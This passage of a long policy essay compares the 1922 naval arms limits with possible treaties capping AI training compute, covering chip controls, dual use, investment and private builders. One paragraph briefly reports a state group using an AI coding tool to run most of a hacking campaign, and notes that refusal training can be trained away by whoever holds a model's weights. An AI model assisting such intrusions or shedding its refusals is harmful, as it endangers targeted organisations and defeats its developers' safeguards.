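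Beijing is holding back legal imports. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. That is nearly as many chips as Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smuggling through 2025, which is counted in H100s, a chip with the same processing speed. The stored chips would have increased the compute China had at the end of 2025 by about 30 percent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes similar rationing in August, when Beijing required companies to keep most of their American-approved chips outside the mainland. The November rule also makes large overseas sites harder to use.

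Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November its interim chief executive said the shipments had stopped but gave no reason.

### Whether supply can buy an agreement

The chokepoints could support a bargain in which the United States and its allies guarantee China a supply of chips and China accepts limits on large training runs. Suppliers would know how many chips they had sold and could stop deliveries if China broke the agreement. China would gain a steadier supply than smugglers can provide. The naval powers had no such penalty and could respond to a violation only by building more ships.

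Beijing's treatment of the H200 is evidence against this plan. It left 600,000 of the chips in a warehouse while Chinese companies paid triple prices, which suggests that it does not value foreign chips highly. Chinese officials have reportedly told companies that they may buy limited numbers for training but should give priority to Chinese processors for running finished models. A treaty would probably restrict training and provide plenty of chips for ordinary use, which is mainly the work that Beijing wants Chinese processors to do.

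China also has reason to doubt any promise of supply. American policy on AI chips has changed direction several times since 2022, and the latest restrictions took effect on the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), that meeting produced no breakthrough on chips or on China's supplies of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. China dominates rare-earth processing, so it has its own chokepoint. The 1918 exchange of ships for steel suggests that the two countries could trade access to chips for access to rare earths, but such a trade would not by itself limit AI.

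The larger problem is that a China still dependent on foreign chips would be unprotected if an agreement ended. Japan could accept a lower ceiling in 1922 partly because it could build battleships again if the treaty failed, as it later did. In an AI agreement, the United States could leave, expand its own data centers and cut off China's chip supply at the same time. Beijing may therefore want an independent chip industry before it accepts limits, much as the Soviet Union waited until it had caught up in missiles.

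Denial can also provoke the country it is meant to restrain. In 1940 and 1941 the United States cut off Japan's supplies of scrap iron and then oil. Japan decided to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia, and it attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering. Ferguson's fear of a Chinese move against Taiwan fits this precedent, though the comparison is imperfect because a navy soon stops working without fuel, while a data center can run for years without new chips.

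Even without a war, an embargo damages the records that an agreement would need. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled chips vary more than fivefold because smugglers hide their sales. To make an honest opening declaration, China would have to reveal how many chips it had obtained illegally, and the United States would have to promise not to punish the buyers. Licensed sales leave invoices and serial numbers that both sides can check. Washington can use the chokepoints to block sales or to count chips accurately, but the more sales it blocks, the less reliable the count becomes.

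A deal is still possible. Hughes bargained with the American ability to outbuild Japan, and the United States has a similar lead over China in compute. An offer to limit American training runs would directly address Beijing's fear of falling behind and be worth more to China than chips it is already turning away.

### How long the chokepoints may last

Estimates of how long this advantage will last are rough. Dodge and Hochberg cite independent estimates that the chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and think ten is achievable with strict controls. If the advantage really shrank at a steady rate, the share remaining after *t* years with a half-life of *h* years would be

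share remaining = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

If a chokepoint lost half its strength every five years, 66 percent would remain after three years. If it took ten years to lose half, 81 percent would remain. Real chokepoints are unlikely to weaken so steadily. A country may make no usable EUV machines for years and then suddenly solve the last problem, but it would still need time to build enough machines and train people to run them.

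Lithography will probably remain a bottleneck the longest. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government aimed to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Japan took ten years to get from ordering the *Kongō* to completing the *Nagato*, which suggests a similar timescale, though Japan had British help and China is working against an embargo.

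Better training methods also shorten the advantage. In the earlier example of a banned training run, one year of algorithmic progress cut the chips needed to about 9,600 H100s. Several large Chinese internet companies have each legally imported about 10,000 H200s in recent months. An embargo therefore cannot keep China below a fixed level of capability for long, though it may keep China behind the American frontier for years, because American developers benefit from better methods too.

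Chinese factories are replacing imports with chips that won't appear in foreign suppliers' records. An agreement would need inspectors in those factories to keep an accurate count. Washington has the most to offer in exchange for that access now, but Beijing has some reason to wait until it needs foreign chips less.

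## Warships without a civilian market and AI with a vast one

Any limit on AI chips would also affect banks, hospitals and other civilian users. The naval treaties had almost no such side effects because only navies bought battleships. A cap on battleships did not affect shipowners, passengers or exporters.

A battleship would also have made a very poor merchant ship. Its armor and guns took up weight that a merchant ship would have used for cargo, and it needed a crew of about a thousand or more. Commercial shipping continued as before during the building holiday.

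The separation between warships and merchant ships was fairly new. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, says that the United States refused in 1856 to join a ban on privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels. The United States had a small navy and regarded its merchant fleet as a reserve. In the book's introduction, Captain J. O. Fisher of the U.S. Navy writes that specialized warships had set navies apart from merchant fleets only in the last few years. He adds that if every country sank its warships, the one with the largest merchant fleet could rule the sea by fitting its ships with guns and torpedo tubes.

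Fisher's example implies that civilian ships matter more as a limit gets lower. The 1922 treaty left Britain and the United States with about twenty capital ships each, and no armed liner could fight one. A treaty that abolished navies would have had to regulate liners as well. Similarly, a low ceiling on AI training has to cover much more ordinary computing equipment than a high one. MIRI's draft treaty covers even small groups of chips because its ceiling is very low.

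### Liners, tenders and aircraft carriers

The Five-Power Treaty's only article on arming merchant ships, Article XIV, forbade members to prepare them in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by stiffening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. Owners could still build liners as large and fast as they liked. A cable from Washington, *Naval Holiday* (1922), reported that the conference was also likely to forbid subsidies for stronger ships able to carry heavy guns, but the final article did not mention subsidies.

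The 6-inch allowance was a small concession. In November 1939 the German battleships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* took less than an hour to sink the *Rawalpindi*, a British liner that the Royal Navy had armed with eight old 6-inch guns.

Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report as New Zealand's delegate, notes that the treaty limited only the weapons that countries prepared in peacetime. A country at war could suspend its obligations and convert whatever ships it had. Such a treaty's protection therefore depends on how long conversion takes. A liner could not be converted into a battleship, but a good yard could make one into an aircraft carrier in a year or two.

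A carrier needs a long hull, a flat deck and high speed more than it needs thick armor. In 1918, Britain finished the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, the *Argus*, using the hull of an Italian liner. The treaty limited new carriers to 27,000 tons, according to HistoryCentral's chronology of American naval aviation, but it let each power build two of up to 33,000 tons from capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers, the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which together took up 66,000 of the 135,000 tons it could have in carriers.

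Japan converted the battlecruiser *Akagi* under the same rule. Its navy later prepared "shadow carriers," liners and support ships designed for quick conversion.

| Carrier | Original purpose of the hull | Finished as a carrier | Position under the treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Argus* (Britain) | Liner | 1918 | Experimental ship that Britain could replace at any age |
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga* (United States) | Battlecruisers | 1927 | Within the carrier ceiling |
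| *Akagi* (Japan) | Battlecruiser | 1927 | Within the carrier ceiling |
| *Zuihō* (Japan) | Fast oiler, then submarine tender | 1940 | Begun in 1935 as a support ship, outside the carrier ceiling |
| *Jun'yō* and *Hiyō* (Japan) | Liners | 1942 | Begun in 1939, after the treaties had expired |

By 1935 Japan had little of its carrier allowance left. Article XIV covered merchant ships but not a navy's own support ships, so the *Zuihō* could begin as an oiler while the treaties were still in force. For the *Jun'yō* and *Hiyō*, the navy paid about 60 percent of the building costs, and the shipping line accepted a design suited to conversion to carriers. According to the 1922 cable, the conference had been expected to forbid this kind of subsidy.

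The two converted liners each carried about fifty aircraft but could make only about 25 knots, much less than Japan's best carriers. Even so, aircraft from the *Jun'yō* helped sink the American carrier *Hornet* in October 1942. In 1922 a large merchant hull was of little use in a fleet action because guns and armor decided the outcome. Such a hull became much more useful once aircraft could sink battleships, so part of the separation between civilian and military ships disappeared without any change in the treaty.

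### Why the conference did not limit aircraft

The same conference also considered limits on aircraft. Its experts, whose report on limiting aircraft "as to Numbers, Character and Use" appeared in the American trade magazine *Aviation* (1922), recommended no limits on numbers. They said that nobody could cap the peacetime aircraft that a country might easily convert for war, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Air Forces* (1921). On 9 January 1922 the committee of delegates accepted this recommendation and resolved that effective limits on aircraft, "either commercial or military," were impracticable at the time, according to *Naval Holiday*.

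Civil aviation was tiny in 1922. The US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics reported that year that commercial flying had made "very little headway" in the country because it lacked airways, landing fields and federal rules. European airlines depended on subsidies. A limit on aircraft would therefore have cost economies almost nothing at first, although it might have held back an industry that governments hoped would grow. The experts' main difficulty was that civilian aircraft could serve as a hidden reserve of bombers.

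The Allies were facing this problem in Germany. The Treaty of Versailles banned German military aircraft, but the ban had little effect without a definition of civilian aircraft. In 1922 the Allies imposed rules that treated an aircraft as military if it flew faster than about 170 kilometers an hour, could climb above 4,000 meters or carried more than 600 kilograms. The rules also held back ordinary airliners. Several German firms moved production to other countries, including Sweden, Italy and the Soviet Union, and the Allies dropped the rules in 1926.

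Royse explains such failures differently. He argues that conferences restrict only weapons of little military use, and that the Hague conference of 1899 could ban the dropping of projectiles from balloons because balloons were nearly useless for bombing. On this view, governments refused to limit aircraft because they expected them to be very useful in war, and they used civil aviation as an excuse.

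The treaty's limits on aircraft carriers are some evidence against Royse. Governments expected much from carriers too, yet they accepted ceilings on them. Observers could recognize and count finished carriers, whereas a mail plane and a light bomber looked much alike. The evidence is weak because the ceilings were generous. The United States had only one small carrier, still under conversion when the treaty was signed, and gave up nothing by accepting 135,000 tons.

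The treaty limited ships but not aircraft, which left a large gap. Salmond regretted this in 1922 because he saw aircraft as the most dangerous future threat to the battleship. On 10 December 1941, Japanese aircraft sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya. The aircraft flew from land bases, so even full compliance with a limit on carriers would not have prevented the attack.

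### The second attempt, 1932 to 1934

The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, tried to solve the problem by regulating civil aviation too. At the outset, France proposed placing it under international control. A year later, Britain proposed abolishing military aviation if the conference could find a way to control civilian aircraft.

A newspaper report of February 1933, *Regulation of Aviation*, describes the debate on the British plan. Britain's Anthony Eden argued that governments could not abolish air forces or remove the threat of bombing without such control. Hugh Gibson of the United States replied that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable there. The conference referred the question to an 18-member committee.

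By 1933 there was more commerce to protect, and the United States, because of its size, had a particular interest in long-distance flying. Germany, which had a large airline but no legal air force, also opposed international control. There were other obstacles besides civil aviation. Britain wanted to keep the right to bomb rebels in outlying territories, and Germany left the conference in October 1933 over the wider question of equal armaments. The talks petered out in 1934.

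Some of Eden's concern soon proved justified. In January 1936 Germany presented the Heinkel He 111 to the public as a fast airliner, although Heinkel had designed it to serve as a bomber too. Later that year the Junkers Ju 52, a successful airliner, dropped bombs in the Spanish Civil War.

### Two measures of dual use

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give the fullest theory of these cases in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argue that almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so whether a technology is dual use explains little. They use two measures instead.

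The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the military and civilian versions look like, how differently they are made, where and how their owners use them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. When the versions are hard to tell apart, governments need more monitoring to detect cheating.

The second measure is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use makes inspection more dangerous for the country that allows it. An inspector in a drone factory may learn about many other military drones and the trade secrets of commercial ones, while an inspector at an isolated uranium plant learns little about the host's army. In the earlier model, poor distinguishability raises the minimum monitoring an agreement needs, and wide integration lowers the maximum that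 governments will tolerate.

Vaynman and Volpe apply the measures to 24 military technologies, some of which they count in more than one period. They expect agreements to fail in a "dead zone" of technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used. They place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology in this zone. The only agreement covering any of these is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections and which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a large scale.

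Naval vessels have been classed as easy to distinguish but widely used. This fits the 1922 treaty's lack of inspectors. Heavy guns and armor made a battleship easy to identify, while a foreign inspector in the yard might also have seen submarines and merchant ships.

They also class aircraft as easy to distinguish. That fits modern combat aircraft, which several later treaties limited, but the experts in 1921 did not find aircraft easy to distinguish. Aircraft of that period belong closer to the dead zone, although their commercial use was still small. The table places them there and compares both naval cases with two later agreements and with AI.

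| Technology | Telling military from civilian versions | Breadth of use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Easy | One use for the ships themselves, many for shipyards | Limits without inspectors |
| Aircraft, 1922 | Hard | Many military uses, few commercial ones | No limits |
| Nuclear fuel, 1968 | Hard | Few uses of either kind | Limits with inspectors |
| Chemicals, 1993 | Hard | Few military uses, a vast number of commercial ones | Ban with inspectors |
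| AI, 2026 | Very hard | Many uses of both kinds | No limits so far |

The chemical case matters most for AI. Chemical companies supply nearly every industry, and they worried that inspectors would learn their secrets. Negotiators limited what inspectors could see, and the Chemical Weapons Convention still banned the weapons, so a vast civilian market does not by itself rule out an agreement. Little commerce depended on aircraft in 1922, yet governments did not agree to limit them. The two cases suggest that wide military use is a greater obstacle than wide commercial use, although governments may have banned chemical weapons partly because they no longer valued them much.

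### One AI model for civilian and military work

AI combines the difficulties of aircraft and chemicals. OpenAI counted about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, and more than 70 percent of their messages were unrelated to paid work. Businesses also adopt new models quickly. Dodge and Hochberg note that Microsoft, Amazon, Tencent, Huawei and Nvidia added DeepSeek's R1 model to their own services within days or weeks of its release in January 2025.

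Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI to analyze images, translate intercepted messages and write software. They can use the same models as businesses because training on large amounts of text and code produces general skills, which users direct to a particular purpose by typing an instruction. These skills all depend on the same set of parameters, so a model has no separate military part that an agreement could remove.

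Computer security shows how complete the overlap is, because programmers must find a flaw to repair it and attackers must find it to exploit it. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic first gave the model to selected defenders so they could make repairs. Earlier, a group working for the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming tool, to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about thirty companies and government agencies. The group got into roughly four of them.

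Converting a liner into a carrier took more than a year of visible work in a shipyard, and converting an airliner into a bomber took less. An AI model needs no conversion to go from civilian to military use. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which partly separates the two uses, but a government that holds the parameters can remove the refusals with further training.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory gives good reason to expect trouble in controlling military AI by treaty, but their conclusion that such attempts face "insurmountable challenges" goes further than their evidence. They left electricity, microprocessors and other enabling technologies out of their study because governments had little to gain from limiting them, yet they describe AI as an enabling technology too. Their cases therefore cannot show what happens when governments have a strong shared reason to limit such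 a technology. They also ask whether inspectors can tell military AI from civilian AI. Inspectors would not need to do this under an agreement that banned dangerous models for everyone, although they would have to tell forbidden training from permitted work.

As an alternative to limiting possession of AI, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate how countries use it. They acknowledge that violations would be discovered only after the damage was done. The Washington powers tried such a rule for submarines. Britain wanted to abolish the submarine but settled for a second treaty that banned submarine attacks on merchant ships. Under it, Salmond explains, anyone who broke existing rules protecting merchant crews would be tried as if for piracy. France never ratified the treaty, so it never took effect. Later agreements repeated the rules protecting crews, but Germany abandoned them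 early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A promise not to use AI against power grids or hospitals may still be worth having in peacetime, but it would probably be weakest in a war. It also would not address MIRI's concern that developers could lose control of their own AI systems.

### Whether a limit could cover only the largest training runs

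Supporters of a compute cap reply that governments can limit the largest training runs without needing to regulate most AI, leaving people free to use the models that already exist. Only about a dozen developers work near the frontier, so the rule would bind few companies directly. Banks and hospitals use models without training large ones, much as merchants used ships without building battleships.

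A low limit would also leave room for many valuable scientific systems, including specialized ones for research in medicine and materials. One example is AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developers shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. It took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, which is below the 10²² at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval and less than 1/30,000 of a 10²⁶ run.

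Better general models are harder to give up. A customer who pays for the latest model usually wants it to write longer programs, make fewer mistakes or work for hours without help. Those abilities are also useful for hacking and automating AI research, which negotiators would most want to restrict. In 1922 no civilian customer wanted a faster or better-armed battleship, so the delegates did not have to weigh civilian demand against limits on warships.

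The evidence is mixed on how much of AI's commercial value lies at the frontier. Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day in January 2025 because investors feared that DeepSeek's R1, a cheap model that was good enough for many tasks, would reduce demand for expensive chips. Moonshot had more customers for Kimi K3 than it could serve, although its models trail the best American ones by months. But Nvidia's shares later recovered, and developers kept paying for larger training runs. Companies can sell AI that is somewhat behind the frontier, but that doesn't show that they would be content with the same models for ten years.

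The length of a freeze affects its cost more than the value of any single model does. Suppose that each year of progress adds *v* to the yearly value of AI, starting in the following year. A freeze lasting *T* years then loses

total loss = *v* × *T*(*T* − 1)/2

If *v* is $100 billion, a ten-year freeze costs $4.5 trillion. Over the same period, progress at half speed costs half as much, and a one-year halt followed by normal progress costs $900 billion. The $100 billion is only an example, and these totals leave out any harm that the limit prevents. The ten-year naval holiday cost much less in lost commercial value, because the battleships that navies kept in service had never produced any. An AI freeze would give up more value every year, so companies and governments would have a growing reason to end it.

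This favors a slower pace or a short pause over a long freeze, if the aim is an agreement that lasts. The level of the ceiling also matters. A ceiling above today's largest training runs would cost businesses little at first but would not restrain developers until they reached it, whereas MIRI's would restrain them immediately.

Governments could ease one other problem by separating large training runs from ordinary business. Long-range rockets offer a precedent. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch facilities as the armed forces. The Americans asked to inspect both military and space sites, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while the larger space rockets flew from well-known launch centers. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections,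 and the two countries agreed on limits. Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe find that the rockets themselves had also become easier to tell apart.

Developers could likewise do their largest training runs at a few dedicated sites and serve customers elsewhere. Inspectors would then have less reason to enter the data centers that handle business and medical records. The arrangement would cost money, since developers now switch chips between training and serving customers as demand changes. It would also do nothing about small hidden training runs at the other sites.

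## Exhausted treasuries after 1918 and the AI investment boom

Companies can sell the services of the AI models they train, but battleships earned nothing for the governments that paid for them. In 1921 the British, Japanese and American governments also wanted to spend less. The usual explanation, that the war had emptied their treasuries, fits Britain well, Japan in part and the United States hardly at all.

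### The three budgets in 1921

Britain's national debt rose from about £650 million in 1914 to more than £7.5 billion in 1920. Interest and repayments took roughly 30 percent of central government spending, and Britain owed the United States more than $4 billion. Output fell by 9.7 percent in 1921, according to The National Interest. Prime Minister David Lloyd George worried that Washington might respond to a naval race by demanding harsh terms on the war debt.

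The British government had begun cutting military spending long before Hughes spoke. In August 1919 the Cabinet told the armed forces to plan on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. In early 1921 Lloyd George put Lord Lee in charge of the Admiralty with orders to reduce spending whatever the admirals thought. That August he asked a committee under Eric Geddes, a businessman who had once held Lee's post, to find savings across the government. The committee proposed cuts of about £87 million, including £21 million from the navy.

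Japan's navy took about a third of the national budget in 1921–22, as writers often say. A Dutch diplomatic report, summarized in *Japanese preliminary defence budget 1922-1923 reduced* (2022), gives 499 million yen for the navy and 273 million for the army that year, together 49 percent of the budget, which puts the navy's share at about 32 percent. The Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921) reported that armaments would take half the national revenue. Another newspaper report, *Naval Policy*, put the navy at a third of "national income," but this must mean government revenue, because Japan's economy was many times larger than its budget.

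According to 1914-1918-online, the military took more than a quarter of Japan's government spending every year from 1894 to 1945. Japan had profited from the First World War, so its treasury was not exhausted as Britain's was. But its naval building programme had outgrown the economy, which shrank by more than 8 percent in 1921, and the government hoped for loans from Wall Street. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had won approval for the new ships, complained that national wealth had not kept up with naval spending.

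The United States had much more room in its budget. Its federal debt had grown from about $1 billion before the war to $24 billion, but the government ran a surplus of about $500 million in the year to June 1921, and Congress was cutting taxes.

| Country | Navy, 1921–22 | Share of central government spending | Navy, 1922–23 | Share of central government spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £81 million | 7.5% | £56 million | 7% |
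| United States | $477 million | 14.5% | $333 million | 11% |
| Japan | ¥499 million | 32% | ¥394 million | 27% |

The Japanese figures are budgeted amounts and the others are actual spending. All three countries cut their naval spending by between a fifth and a third in a single year. The treaty was not the only cause, since British naval spending had already fallen by almost half in the two years before it.

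The United States Congress was unwilling to pay for naval expansion. Senator William Borah, who led the campaign for a conference, also tried to stop battleship building by cutting the navy's funds, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. President Warren Harding still wanted the navy's six new battlecruisers. Congress was even less likely to pay for big bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. Hughes knew this when he accepted Japan's demand for a freeze on Pacific fortifications, giving up bases that the United States probably would not have built.

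### Why governments wanted a treaty as well as cuts

A government that cuts its navy saves money, but it keeps its relative position only if its rivals make matching cuts. Japan's budget for 1922–23 illustrates this. The navy first asked for 479 million yen. In November 1921, before there was a treaty, the government reduced this by 85 million but apparently left the battleship programme alone. Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister who had just become prime minister, later told parliament that the conference would allow lower military spending and leave a small surplus.

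Harding told a journalist that if the other powers refused to agree, the United States would join the race in earnest, and he expected their refusal to help him get the money from Congress. Lloyd George had warned his colleagues in December 1920 that Britain would be competing against "the greatest resources in the world." Hughes knew that Britain could not realistically afford a race, according to Navy General Board.

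The treaty therefore depended on the three powers' unequal finances. If none of them had been able to build, the race would have ended without an agreement. Britain and Japan had a reason to sign because the United States could afford to keep building, and the American government had a reason to offer terms because Congress might not let it do so.

Winston Churchill later held down naval spending as Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, to cut taxes and balance the budget (International Churchill Society, 2012). At the time of the 1927 Geneva conference, he argued that each country's economic circumstances were the real limit on its navy, and that treaties were welcome but unnecessary. The conference failed even though the British budget was still under strain. Governments wanted to spend less because they were short of money, but that did not determine how many cruisers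 each should have.

A simple model separates a wish to spend less from a wish for mutual limits. Suppose each of two states is deciding whether to build a new round of weapons or AI systems, where

- *c* is the cost of building,
- *r* is the commercial return,
- *a* is the value of not being left behind by the other state, and
- *d* is the harm each state suffers from the race itself, such as a greater risk of war or of losing control of an AI system.

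Each state keeps building while *r* + *a* > *c*. If both stop together, neither falls behind, so both gain when *c* + *d* > *r*. A treaty is useful only when both inequalities hold. If the first fails, the states stop without a treaty, and if the second fails, they prefer to keep building.

Battleships earned no return, so a joint halt saved money even for a government that saw no danger in the race. If investors are right about AI's profits, a joint halt to AI development would mean giving up those profits. For example, if development costs 100 and returns 130, the two states gain from stopping only if each values avoiding the danger at more than the 30 in lost profit.

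### Investors and customers pay for AI

Five American companies expect to make capital investments of up to $828 billion in 2026, much of it in data centers and chips. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta, and up to $88 billion for SpaceX. The total is not far below the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defense.

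*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) covers a slightly different group of companies, with Oracle in place of SpaceX. The companies' capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. This year, for the first time, it will exceed the cash they earn from operations. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American data centers will require about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6 percent of the country's output each year. That is a larger share than canals, railroads or telecommunications took in their boom years.

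AI developers are raising money on a similar scale. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had raised about $93.5 billion from the share sale in its stock market listing, and that seven chip and cloud companies had bought another $26 billion of its shares. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had raised about $75 billion in June. OpenAI's president expects his company to be ready to list in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

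Customers pay too, though much less than investors so far. Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times its revenue in the same months of 2025. It also recorded a net loss of $104 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). A loss of that size probably includes large accounting charges that used no cash. OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and below its targets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

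Governments therefore have little to save by agreeing to limits. The American government is under real fiscal strain and, as Ferguson points out, now spends more on interest than on defense, but it is not paying for most of the data centers. A treaty that stopped their construction would reduce private investment and leave most of the federal deficit in place. Finance ministries, which had good reason to support a naval treaty in 1922, have reason to oppose limits on AI in 2026.

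The present benefit to the public finances is nevertheless modest. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman uses a U.S. Federal Reserve model to estimate that data center construction has raised American output by only about 0.3 percent, because the country imports about three quarters of the additional equipment and buildings by value. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6 percent and has lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

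A 0.6 percent increase in output is worth about $200 billion a year. If the federal government collects 17 percent of that in tax, it gains around $35 billion, which is small compared with a deficit of well over $1 trillion. Furman's estimate leaves out any rise in productivity, for which he sees only faint signs. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, also finds small effects on productivity so far. Governments that protect the boom are mostly protecting growth they expect later, and those expectations can change faster than an established source of tax revenue.

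### What a financial bust would change

Investors have begun to doubt some of the spending. Four of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez lists spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter. Chip shares dropped sharply on 5 November, two days after American voters rejected data centers in local ballots, as Oreskovic (2026) describes in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. Later that month the Nasdaq index fell 10 percent in a week, its steepest weekly fall since 2020, before prices began to recover.

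Croucher (2026) argues in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that AI could do well even if many of its investors lose money. He points to the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which ended in many bankruptcies but left networks that customers later needed. The European Central Bank has warned that borrowing could lead to overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy. But it found that the big companies' earnings had broadly kept up with expectations.

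In the model, a bust means that *r* falls below *c*. Stopping together would then save money, as it did in 1921. But shareholders do not benefit from *a*, the strategic value of keeping up with a rival country, so private companies would cut their spending even without a treaty. The race would slow, but it could resume when profits recovered. A bust would create demand for mutual limits only if governments wanted to keep building at public expense and found the cost painful.

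Governments in a slump might want to build and not find the spending painful. Politicians in 1921 believed that lower government spending would restore prosperity, and the stock market crash of 1929 led them to return to naval limits as an easy way to save money. By the mid-1930s, many had concluded that public spending could end a slump. President Franklin Roosevelt put nearly $250 million into new warships soon after taking office in 1933, and Congress approved more than a hundred ships the next year. The same depression therefore encouraged naval limits in 1930 and naval building a few years later. A government facing an AI bust today could well choose to rescue data center companies, especially if it thought China was catching up.

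An AI bust might also be too mild to change policy. Furman's model treats boom and bust as roughly symmetrical, so the end of the boom would take about half a percentage point off American growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession. By comparison, Britain lost almost a tenth of its output in 1921. Furman warns that his model is only one guide. If a fall in share prices led to widespread defaults on debt, the damage could be much worse.

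The losses would probably also be uneven between countries. The slump of 1921 hit all three naval powers, whereas an AI bust would start with American companies and their lenders. China pays for more of its chip industry with public money, including a state fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) set up in 2024, and could keep investing while American companies cut back. The United States would then want a deal more but have less to bargain with. Harding's threat to build more warships worked because the United States could best afford to do so.

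A bust could still be a good time to sign an agreement. Companies would have few expansion plans to give up, much as Britain in 1921 gave up four battlecruisers that its Treasury had no intention of funding. The limit would begin to constrain them only when demand recovered, and by then it would already be law. But governments would need another reason to want the limit, most likely fear of what more capable AI could do.

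### Shortages of power, memory and chips

Physical shortages could slow AI even if investors kept paying. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites have become as important to AI's expansion as better models and chips. Carollo and colleagues find that the data center boom has raised memory chip prices. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

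Local opposition could worsen the shortage of sites. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the new US data center capacity expected in 2028 (Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026)).

Companies facing a shortage pay more for memory, build their own power stations or look for land in another state. Governments also try to ease the shortage by speeding up permits or subsidizing chip factories. A treaty would not relieve the shortage, so the shortage gives neither government a reason to want one. In 1921, by contrast, a treaty directly relieved the pressure on government budgets.

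Shortages can make some concessions easier to make, however. If American companies cannot connect more than a certain amount of capacity to the grid by 2028, the United States loses little by accepting a ceiling just above that amount. China might still value the promise if it feared that Washington would find a way around the shortage. This would resemble Hughes's offer on Guam and the Philippines, which mattered to Japan although Congress did not want to fund the bases. China could make a similar offer based on the number of advanced chips it can obtain, but Beijing would have to accept a lower ceiling than Washington's, as Tokyo did.

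Such a ceiling would mainly restrict companies later, once new power stations and chip factories had eased the shortages. Britain's experience suggests that a limit of this kind can hold for some years. Britain accepted the battleship limits when it could not afford to exceed them, and it kept to them until they expired at the end of 1936, by which time it had begun to rearm. An AI ceiling would be harder to maintain, because companies would give up income that larger data centers could have earned, whereas a larger battle fleet would have earned Britain nothing.

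## State navies, private AI companies and who can be bound

Navies owned the ships that the naval treaties limited, so governments were binding only themselves when they limited finished fleets. Limits on shipbuilding also had to bind private companies, which built many of the warships. In Britain, no law stopped these companies from building more for anyone who would pay.

### Private yards with one main customer

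The Royal Navy's own dockyards could build all the wooden ships it wanted. *Warship Building on the Clyde* (Peebles, 1986) traces how the Admiralty turned to private firms for the skills to build iron hulls and steam engines. Britain laid down more than three million tons of warships between 1889 and 1914, and private companies built a growing share of them. In 1921 the Admiralty ordered all four of its new battlecruisers from private yards. In New Jersey, the private company New York Shipbuilding was finishing the battleship *Washington*.

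British shipbuilders had almost no customers for warships besides their own government. Apart from Yarrow, which specialised in destroyers, the Clyde yards won few foreign orders. In July 1923 a minister told Parliament that the only war vessel being built in Britain for a foreign government was a motor boat for Siam (Hansard, 1923). A government that wanted fewer battleships could therefore stop ordering them, and no other customer would take its place.

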